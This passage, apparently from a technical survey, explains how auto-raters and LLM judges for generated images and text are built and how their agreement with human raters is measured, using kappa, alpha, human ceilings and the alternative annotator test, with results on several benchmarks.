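According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, HPSv2 annotators were instructed to consider both how well an image matched the prompt and its quality, but to give quality precedence. In the cups example, an annotator following that rule should rank B first. A model that learns from such rankings should give B the higher score, correctly reproducing its training data even though the prompt asked for three cups.

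Xu, Liu and colleagues used a more detailed procedure in *ImageReward*, starting with real users' prompts from the public DiffusionDB collection and four to nine generated pictures for each. Annotators categorised each prompt, flagged any problems with it, rated the pictures on each criterion, and then ranked them by preference. Written guidance covered trade-offs between the criteria, and inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. After two months, the team had usable rankings for 8,878 prompts. Ranking produces comparisons faster than showing two pictures at a time, because a ranking of nine pictures contains up to 36 pairs. The average was about 15 pairs per prompt.

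Although annotators had rated match and fidelity separately, the ImageReward model learned only from the rankings and combines the criteria in a single score. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as text models, with pictures in place of answers. The model soon began to overfit, meaning that it fit its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Xu and colleagues reduced this by leaving some of the starting model's layers unchanged.

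PickScore's voters judged pictures made from their own prompts, so a user who needed exactly three cups could reject B, while another who only wanted an attractive table could choose it. The vote records only which picture won. If A and B differ in sharpness, lighting and number of cups, a vote for A doesn't show which difference mattered. To learn that the number matters, the model needs many votes in which the picture with the right number wins despite other differences.

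The architecture also affects what a model can learn from a vote. PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's design of one vector for the text and one for the picture, and are trained to place preferred pictures closer to their prompts. They therefore still have the limits of a single comparison between two vectors. ImageReward starts from BLIP, which uses cross-attention to let each word draw on different parts of the picture, so it can connect "left" with the cups and the book before it produces a score. HPSv3 starts from a model that can already follow instructions and discuss pictures, and changes its output from words to a score. Its training data includes real photographs and pictures from newer generators than those used to train the 2023 scoring models.

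An early experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how far a picture's match to its prompt can diverge from how much people like it. They ranked six image generators using 100 prompts from real users. ImageReward put the generators in the same order, while the order by CLIP score had a correlation of 0.60 with theirs. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came first by CLIP score but fourth in the human ranking. The average CLIP scores were also close, with five of the six generators between 0.261 and 0.276. The experiment is weak evidence about ImageReward's accuracy today, because it covered only six generators from 2022 and the team that built ImageReward did the ranking. The four preference models vary considerably on pictures from current generators.

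A question-answering rater can show that picture B has the wrong number of objects, but PickScore gives only a higher or lower score. That score may also reflect voters' preferences unrelated to the prompt or technical quality, such as preferences about the appearance of the people in the pictures.

### Asking a general model to judge

Multimodal prompted judges are general models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that accept pictures as well as text. Typically, an image network turns patches of the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the instruction's text. Unlike the other raters, a prompted judge can measure match, technical quality or liking, depending on what the developer asks. It should pick A if asked which picture follows the prompt more exactly, and B if asked which looks more professional. If asked only which picture is better, its choice depends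 on how much weight it gives to a wrong number of cups.

The wording of the instructions may favour one answer even when the developer intends a general judgement. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) prints the instructions for its judge, which receives the prompt, two pictures and a rubric. The judge must rank the pictures by "overall quality", without ties, and then give a reason. Although the judge has the prompt, a model that takes "quality" literally would choose B. Because the ranking comes before the reason, only a model that reasons before it starts its reply can weigh the fourth cup against the better light before choosing.

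Judging one picture at a time is harder for these models than comparing two, partly because they give so many pictures the same score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by having it score each generated picture in Multimodal RewardBench 2 separately. The model gave the picture people preferred a higher score in only 26.5% of pairs. Counting each tie as half a success raised the result to 58.0%, which implies that the model gave both pictures the same score in about 63% of pairs. So many ties are of little use to a developer choosing the best of several pictures.

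### Rubrics derived from votes

Preference models learn how people choose, but their criteria aren't written down. Prompted judges follow written criteria, which may not match people's preferences. Two methods from 2026 try to combine the strengths of both by extracting a written rubric from human votes and giving it to a general model to apply.

Kao and colleagues begin with 256 pairs of pictures for which people have already chosen a winner. Gemini 3 Flash receives each pair together with the human choice, explains what might have made the winner better, and turns the explanation into general rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then checks every picture against every rule by answering "yes" or "no", and the method records the probability of "yes", much as VQAScore does for the whole prompt. A picture's score is a weighted sum over the rules:

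$$\text{score} = \sum_{j} w_j\, p_j$$

Here *p*<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the picture satisfies rule *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that rule. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the human choices most probable. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two pictures' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes those of redundant or unhelpful rules to zero, and the method keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights. Allowing negative weights brought almost no benefit and would have let a picture lose points for satisfying a rule.

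The procedure then looks for pairs that the current rules rank incorrectly. It gives 16 of them to Gemini, asks what the rules have missed, and adds new rules based on the replies. After ten rounds, it keeps the rule set that agreed best with human choices on separate pairs. The process takes two to four hours on four graphics cards. The small number of votes is a little misleading because the method uses an existing preference model to help find 256 informative pairs in a much larger collection.

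The learned rules help explain why an attractive picture with the wrong number of cups might win. In one set, which Kao and colleagues derived from HPSv3's training data, realistic and sophisticated lighting has the highest weight, 1.52. The rule that a picture should include every specific descriptor from the prompt has a weight of 0.78. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, favors composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy, including the number of objects, when one picture is much more attractive.

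Suppose these were the only three rules. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are the learned ones.

| Rule | Weight | Probability of "yes" for A | Probability of "yes" for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated lighting | 1.52 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| All specific descriptors present | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Composition before literal accuracy | 0.76 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weighted score | | 1.46 | 2.37 |

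B wins easily, and would still win 1.76 to 1.16 without the composition rule. The lighting rule alone gives B a 0.91 advantage, nearly three times what B loses on descriptors. An alignment score based on correct answers to its questions would rank A first.

A second set of rules for the same judge, derived from PickScore's data, does include one for respecting numbers and spatial arrangements. But that rule has a weight of only about 0.22, compared with 1.14 for the rule about avoiding visible defects such as smudged textures. Even if A were certain to satisfy the numbers rule and B were certain to fail it, B would roughly cancel A's advantage if its probability of satisfying the defects rule were 0.2 higher.

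These weights don't directly measure what people care about. If Qwen3-VL-8B counts unreliably, its answers about the number of objects will predict human choices poorly, and the regression will give the rule about number a low weight even if people care about it a great deal. Several rules also overlap, so the regression may divide one concern's weight among them. Other rules depend on a comparison, such as whether a picture "prioritizes" atmosphere over the number of objects, but the judge has to answer "yes" or "no" without seeing the alternative.

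Auto-Rubric as Reward also starts from human choices, but its final rubric has no numerical weights and the judge compares two pictures directly. For each labelled pair, a model writes five possible rubrics that would explain the human choice. A separate call then applies each rubric to the same pair. If a rubric leads to the wrong winner, the model revises it up to five times, and the method discards it if it still fails. About 87% of the rubrics passed on the first try, and fewer than 4% were discarded. The check tests each rubric only on the choice it was written to explain, so it removes obvious failures but doesn't show that the rubric gives the real reason for the choice.

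The method then merges the surviving rubrics into one, and as few as 100 labelled pairs can be enough to build it. The published rubric for generated pictures, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, has ten themes, including lighting, texture, anatomy, composition and colour. One theme covers legible and correctly spelled text, which would have helped with the misspelled museum sign. No theme covers the number of objects or whether they are on the correct side of each other. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes its rubrics as specific to each prompt, but in its main experiments the judge uses the same merged rubric for every prompt of a given type. In the cups example, nearly all of that rubric's criteria would direct the judge's attention to things that B does better.

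RubricRL, an earlier method that Kao and colleagues describe, writes a new checklist for every prompt. A request for three red apples might produce separate items for the number, colour and placement of the apples. A multimodal model scores each item, and all items count equally. This is close to what TIFA and DSG do. Like them, it would catch the fourth cup but could easily miss picture A's blur, because it mainly covers what the prompt states.

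Both methods that learn from votes improved on the judges they started with, although the benefit was often smaller for stronger judges. In Kao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people 59.4% of the time when it chose directly between two pictures, and learned rules raised this to as much as 62.5%. The same comparison for Gemini 3 Flash showed a rise from 70.8% to at most 71.4%. Scoring a picture with twenty rules requires twenty calls to the judge, which the team estimates takes about 3,400 times as much computation as using a preference model based on CLIP.

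The weights may also need to change with the kind of picture. Kao and colleagues warn that rules learned from one collection of votes can be weighted wrongly for prompts that involve a lot of lettering or an unusual style. They suggest keeping the wording of the rules and refitting only the weights on a small sample of votes about the new kind of picture. A publisher of counting books could do this with votes from its own editors, but the regression would have grounds to raise the weight on number only if the judge could count the objects in a picture.

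## How agreement with people is measured

To find out whether an auto-rater can count, a publisher of counting books has to compare the auto-rater's verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is how often the verdicts match when editors and the auto-rater judge the same 100 pictures. Whether 90% is a good result depends on how often the verdicts would match by chance and how often two editors would agree with each other.

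### Allowing for chance

Suppose the editors say that 90 of the 100 pictures show the right number of objects. An auto-rater that always answers "yes" agrees with them on 90 pictures without looking at any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no". For the auto-rater that always answers "yes", *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals *p*<sub>o</sub>, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

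Another auto-rater might label 90 pictures "yes" and 10 "no", and also match the editors on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is then 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. If the editors and the auto-rater each labeled half the pictures "yes" and matched on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80.

Kappa can also make close agreement look poor when raters give almost every output the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students checked whether GPT-5.4's analyses of human-rights cases contained each of four required steps. They disagreed on only 11 of 240 steps, but their Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.14. Nearly every answer was "yes", so chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement.

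Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the raters' labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Because alpha pools everyone's labels, it is slightly lower than kappa when two raters use the labels in different proportions.

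### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another, so an auto-rater can't agree with all of them. Researchers usually compare its agreement with people to the human ceiling, which is the agreement between human raters on the same items.

Zheng and colleagues measured agreement using six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. On the first part of the questions, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included, and 81% of the time on pairs where neither chose a tie. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often, 66% and 85% of the time by the same two measures.

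GPT-4 could exceed the "ceiling" because people make mistakes and have personal tastes that others don't share. Suppose each person gives the more popular verdict 89.4% of the time. Two people then agree on about 81% of pairs, as they did on MT-Bench, but a judge that always gave the more popular verdict would agree with each person 89.4% of the time. If some pairs are harder than others, the best possible figure is a little lower. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the ideal judge under their measure always predicts the majority vote. GPT-4's 85% was therefore higher than the 81% agreement between people, but probably below the best possible result.

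Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's explanation to people whose votes differed from GPT-4's. People called the explanation reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. Some of the original votes may have been mistakes, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone whose first vote was sound.

The ceiling on agreement also depends on which pairs researchers keep. Leaving out ties removes many of the hardest pairs. Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree, as Hu and colleagues did for Multimodal RewardBench 2, has the same effect.

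### Single outputs and whole systems

Everything so far concerns item-level agreement, which is agreement on individual outputs. It can differ widely from system-level agreement, which is whether the auto-rater ranks generators as people would. A developer comparing generators may care more about system-level agreement.

Suppose people compare generators X and Y on 100 prompts and prefer X on 60. Two auto-raters each get 30 of the 100 verdicts wrong. The first makes errors at the same rate whichever generator people preferred, so it gets 18 of X's 60 wins and 12 of Y's 40 wins wrong. The second makes all 30 errors on pairs where people preferred X, perhaps because it scores Y's style highly.

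| | People | Unrelated errors | Errors that favour Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for X | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Wins for Y | 40 | 46 | 70 |
| Verdicts that match people's | | 70 | 70 |

Both auto-raters have 70% agreement with people, but only the first ranks X above Y. If people prefer X with probability *h* and an auto-rater gets every kind of pair wrong with the same probability *e*, X's expected share of its votes is:

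$$w = 0.5 + (1 - 2e)(h - 0.5)$$

As long as *e* is below 0.5, X's lead shrinks but doesn't reverse. A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. The standard error is five percentage points with 100 comparisons, so 54 wins could easily be luck, but it falls to one point with 2,500. More comparisons wouldn't correct the second auto-rater, because its estimate would only settle closer to 30% for X.

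An auto-rater can agree with people on most items and still rank two close generators in the wrong order. If people prefer X to Y on 52 of 100 prompts, and an auto-rater matches them on 95 but favours Y in all five of its errors, X gets only 47 wins and ranks below Y.

Rank correlation is a common measure of system-level agreement. Kendall's tau, which counts pairs in the same order, is one version. Another is Spearman's rho, which uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each of *n* systems:

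$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

If an auto-rater ranks five generators as people do except that it swaps the top two, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8. Both values are high, but a developer who used the auto-rater to pick the best generator would choose the one people rank second.

High rank correlations are also easier to get when the systems differ widely in quality. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for those with very different win rates. Zheng and colleagues also found that the chatbots' average win rates under GPT-4 closely followed those under human judges. But the six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, to GPT-4 itself. The result therefore gives little evidence that GPT-4 can rank two chatbots of similar quality, which is the comparison a developer is most likely to need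 help with.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest comparison of judges on these measures. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models by nine providers, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may understate what those models can do.

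MT-Bench supplies human preferences. JudgeBench labels which of two answers is objectively correct, and RewardBench labels one answer in each pair as the better.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 78.8–85.1 | 0.376–0.511 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 64.5–96.4 | 0.271–0.875 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 82.9–95.6 | 0.616–0.898 | 10.2 |

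Chance can't account for the size of the gap between percentage agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation", attribute it to chance, and conclude that percentage agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on MT-Bench was 84.9%, and its reported kappa was 0.51. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be one half and kappa would be 0.70. With three equally common verdicts, which is how Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.77.

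Ties more likely explain most of the difference. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't say whether kappa leaves them out too, but they list "tie" among MT-Bench's labels and use one third as the chance level, which implies that kappa includes them. If so, the percentage and the kappa are calculated from different sets of pairs.

Suppose people prefer answer A on 40 of 100 pairs, prefer B on 40 and declare 20 ties. Suppose also that a judge never declares a tie, chooses A and B equally often, and matches people on 68 of the 80 decided pairs. Its reported agreement, which excludes ties, is 85%, but its agreement over all 100 pairs is only 68%. Chance agreement over all 100 pairs is 0.40, so kappa is 0.47. Norman and colleagues give a kappa of 0.48 for 85% agreement on MT-Bench.

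Other figures also point to ties. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. With a chance level of one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. RewardBench has no ties, and the two-verdict formula predicts every judge's kappa there to within about 0.04. Kappa and alpha are also identical to three decimal places for all 21 judges on RewardBench, while on MT-Bench kappa is higher for every judge, by 0.005 to 0.020, so the judges must have used MT-Bench's labels in different proportions from people. A preference for one position could also cause this gap, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such preference and still has a gap of 0.011. The hypothetical judge that never declares a tie would have a gap of about 0.014.

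A kappa of 0.45 on MT-Bench is also better than it looks, because human agreement there is only slightly higher. Calderon and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.49 among three experts on 120 MT-Bench items, with ties as a separate label. The samples differ, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that most of the 21 judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. Norman and colleagues' checklist for validating judges recommends reporting kappa and testing on at least two benchmarks, but it doesn't include measuring human agreement, and a kappa is hard to interpret without that.

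They also found that judges' ranks by kappa changed between benchmarks, with 11 of the 21 moving at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. But most of the movement involves MT-Bench. The JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with each other, but only about 0.5 with the MT-Bench ranking.

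Ties seem to explain part of this as well. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth on MT-Bench by percentage agreement but 13th by kappa. Ranking the MT-Bench judges by percentage agreement, excluding ties, raises the correlation with JudgeBench to about 0.66 and with RewardBench to about 0.69. The rest may reflect the difference between what people like and what is correct. Small margins also matter, because the kappas of neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average, while each kappa has a standard error of at least 0.01.

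### Repeating a verdict is not enough

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it judges the same items again. A biased judge can still score high, since one that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues measured this reliability with alpha over three to five runs. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988, and these two had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

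The size of the bias is uncertain because two of Norman and colleagues' results conflict. Their measure implies that Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time, but they also report that swapping the answers changed 18.9% of its verdicts. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position's share would be only 59%. Rerunning the judge with the answers in the same order would not reveal the bias or the changed verdicts.

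Other judges are less consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, but for each judge there were eight pairs where this share was above 20%.

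Setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining variation may not be random, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, and a judge with a position bias would change its verdict when the order changed. Rewording the instructions also affected the results. On ten of the questions, two prompts with the same meaning produced a different majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

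A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took a vote over 11 runs. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. These are hard cases by design, since both answers to each question were good and the judges' average scores for them barely differed. The percentages measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, not with a human one.

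The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, where its reported agreement was 84.9%. Because the comparison used only 29 questions and two small models from one company, it is weak evidence about judges in general.

Agreement between judges could still be useful if it showed that they were right. Raina and colleagues tested whether it does, using harder material. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights with three kinds of prompt: basic instructions, a step-by-step method written by a legal expert, and a method the model derived from the Court's official guide. Law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) scored each step of the analysis from 1 to 5 for how fully it covered the Court's own reasoning, with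 0 for a missing step.

The judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average score. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own and can't replace human evaluation.

That conclusion is less secure because the students agreed so little that even the average of three scores is mostly noise. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single score, the average has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. If the judges and students were measuring exactly the same quality, with independent errors, the expected correlation would be about √(0.41 × 0.23), or 0.31. This estimate is rough, partly because most scores were 4 or 5, but the observed correlations are not far below it. The study therefore can't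 show that the judges were measuring the wrong thing, though it also gives no good reason to trust them on single analyses.

The students and judges did rank the prompts in the same order, giving the expert's method the highest average, followed by the official guide and then the basic instructions. One would expect this if most of the errors on single analyses were unrelated to the prompt, but two random rankings of three items would also match one time in six.

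### When a model may replace a rater

None of these statistics gives a threshold for when a model is good enough. Calderon and colleagues propose a rule, the alternative annotator test, which compares the model with each human rater in turn. The test needs at least three human raters and a sample of 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Anna is one of the raters. The researcher sets her verdicts aside and checks, for each item, whether she or the model agrees better with the remaining people. Items on which they do equally well count for both. The model's score, *ρ*<sup>f</sup>, is the share of items on which it does at least as well as Anna, and hers, *ρ*<sup>h</sup>, is the share on which she does at least as well as the model. The model beats Anna if a statistical test supports:

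$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison for every rater, corrects for the number of tests, and may use the model if it beats at least half of the raters.

The allowance can decide the result. If Anna does better than the model on 15 of 100 items, worse on 10 and equally well on 75, the model scores 0.85 and she scores 0.90. If she is an expert, the model only has to exceed 0.70, so it clearly passes against her. If she is a crowd worker, it has to exceed 0.80, and a five-point margin is not significant with 100 items. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may still be somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

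Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, in some cases only after the researchers changed the prompt. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, no model passed with plain instructions, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed when the prompt included four examples.

The exception was MT-Bench, although GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of its items. The test is harder to pass when people disagree, because it is harder to tell whether the model or the excluded person is closer to the rest. MT-Bench items also had only about two expert verdicts each, so removing one usually left a single person to compare with. The evidence was too weak to justify replacing the experts, but this doesn't mean the models were worse than them.

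The original test also needs the same people to rate all the items, which rules out most crowdsourced votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly samples items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates alpha. By default, disagreement (one minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.50, the researcher must be confident that alpha stays above 0.45 after the replacement.

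Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs. Using each judge's best prompting method raised this to 95, but choosing the best of five methods also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the raters have too little agreement for a model to preserve. The law students' scores had an alpha of 0.09, which is below this threshold.

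Both tests pool the items regardless of which generator produced them. If people agreed with each other on only 70% of pairs, the auto-rater whose 30 errors all favoured Y could pass either test and still rank the wrong generator first. A developer can catch this by comparing each generator's win rate when the auto-rater judges with its win rate when people judge the same pairs.

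## How agreement varies with the kind of task

A publisher's auto-rater may rank picture generators the way its editors do but rank children's stories differently. A program or an expert can verify some judgements, such as whether a sum is right, but others are matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better. An auto-rater can be good at one kind and poor at the other, which is probably one reason the ranking of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested changed from one benchmark to another.

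### Answers that someone can check

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong. They had GPT-4o answer exam questions, puzzles, competition maths and coding problems, all with known solutions, several times each. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Of the pairs, 154 cover college-level knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and a judge has to find the mistake.

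A prompted judge sees each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and passes only if it picks the correct answer both times. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0%. In the original tests, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, although the pairs may be unusually hard for it because it wrote them. Preference models rate each answer separately, so the order makes no difference and guessing would give 50%. They scored 59% to 64%, according to a review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

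The strongest judges now do better than those results. GPT-5 scored 84.9% in the tests by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, and the best judge in Norman and colleagues' study reached 96.4%. A model that can solve the problem can usually tell which answer is right, so judges improve on this kind of task as models get better at solving problems.

Tan and colleagues avoided human votes because people who are short of time may choose the longer or more plausible answer to a hard problem, even if it is wrong. They think a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider its style. An auto-rater that follows this order will sometimes correctly disagree with ordinary voters, but a developer who wants to predict votes would count those disagreements as errors.

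*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of task, with 1,865 prompts in six categories. In most categories, the auto-rater must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. "Focus" tests whether the auto-rater rejects answers that miss the point of the request. "Ties" uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. An auto-rater should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. The table shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference model with 8 billion parameters, and two prompted judges.

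| Category | Prompts | How the team established the right answer | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human checks | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
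| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

Skywork has the best average of the three, at 84.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beats it by 12 points on maths. Gemini can work through a calculation before it answers, while Skywork, as a preference model, has to produce its score directly. Skywork's largest lead over Gemini is on focus, where an answer to a slightly different question may be recognisable without any calculation.

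The lowest scores are for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", even though a few lines of code can check this perfectly. A language model reads tokens instead of letters, and one stray "u" hardly affects how good an answer seems. The scores are also lower than they would be on pairs, because the auto-rater has to pick one good answer out of four. If the three bad answers are equally bad, an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula converts Claude Opus 4's 41.9% to about 68% on pairs, and Skywork's 66.3% to about 86%.

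The factuality scores call for some caution because two language models supplied the labels and the team only spot-checked them. If those models missed a false claim, an auto-rater that caught it would be marked wrong.

Safety judgments can be only partly checked, since the right response to a risky request depends on a policy about what a model should refuse. Malik and colleagues were cautious about cases where users might reasonably disagree, which helps explain the high scores. The three 2026 models that Hossain and colleagues tested did much worse on a different set of safety pairs than on pairs from RewardBench. A high safety score on one benchmark may just mean that the auto-rater's judgments and the benchmark's labels reflect the same policy on what to refuse.

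### Stories, poems and slogans

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested auto-raters on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which ranged from poems to advertising copy. After a screening step removed texts with serious errors, trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (flawed or off topic) to 3 (good enough to publish). The test included only pairs where at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

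On average, fourteen prompted judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time, and four ordinary preference models 52.7%. *Beyond Correctness* understates these results by calling both statistically indistinguishable from chance. On 1,800 pairs, the standard error of one judge's score is about 1.2 points, so a score of 53.9% would be more than three standard errors above chance. Some auto-raters also did much better than the averages. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a prompted judge from ByteDance, scored 68.7% on the English pairs.

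One model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% in English, which the abstract reports as the figure for preference models that write out their reasoning before they score. Over both languages, the three models of this type averaged about 65%, and two of them never scored above 63%. Prompted judges with built-in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the other prompted judges. The evidence that reasoning improves judgements of creative writing therefore comes mostly from one model, and its high score may be due to its training instead.

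Some of the detailed results in *Beyond Correctness* are also doubtful. Two different preference models have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres and the same English average, which is probably a copying error. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poems are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 pairs. If so, the standard error of a score near 50% would be 15 points. That would weaken the evidence for the large differences between genres that the paper emphasizes, such as one preference model's scores of 18.2% on Chinese poems (2 out of 11) and 61.5% on Chinese role-play.

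Other studies of creative work give mixed results. *LitBench* (2025), which measures preference by Reddit upvotes on stories, found that the strongest prompted judges performed nearly as well as models trained specifically for the task. Upvotes can reflect things besides style, so its pairs may give a judge more cues than pairs that researchers have screened for errors. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how auto-raters and human panels ranked language models. The rank correlation was typically 0.35 or lower, and switching to another auto-rater often changed the ranking. The paper advises against using auto-raters to choose or rank models for this kind of work.

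### Two kinds of failure

Adding a reference answer to the prompt or using a stronger model will often fix an auto-rater's mistakes on maths problems, and in principle an auto-rater could judge every answer correctly. But an auto-rater that prefers the less popular of two poems may not have made a mistake. Its preferences may be consistent but different from the annotators', and improving its reasoning wouldn't necessarily bring them closer.

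The labels are also less certain for matters of taste. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B. A would win a majority vote of three readers only 65% of the time, so an auto-rater that always picked the more popular story would match the label on only 65% of such pairs. If 90% of readers preferred A, it would match on 97%. *Beyond Correctness* required a clear difference in scores, which removed many of the close cases, so the highest agreement its auto-raters could reach was above 65%. That maximum would be lower on a test that kept every pair.

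Tasks in an expert field can have fixed answers or depend on judgment. JudgeBench's knowledge questions include law exams with fixed answers, so the auto-rater only has to identify the right one. But the law students in Raina and colleagues' study barely agreed when scoring how well an analysis covered a court's reasoning, so no model could be expected to agree closely with them. For a developer, whether two lawyers would give the same verdict matters more than whether the task is about law.

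Of the seven preference models in *Beyond Correctness*, three did at least six points better in English than in Chinese, and one did nearly seven points better in Chinese. The median scores for the preferred text and the other text were 3 and 1 in Chinese, compared with 3 and 2 in English, so the Chinese pairs should have been easier. But the two languages had different prompts and mostly different annotators, so the results don't show how much of any gap comes from language.

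### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Choosing between two pictures involves both kinds of judgement, since a person may care about a misspelled sign, the light in the sky or both. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating pictures, editing them, producing text and pictures together, and reasoning about pictures. In the reasoning task, an auto-rater has to prefer a response with a correct answer and sound reasoning to one with a serious error.

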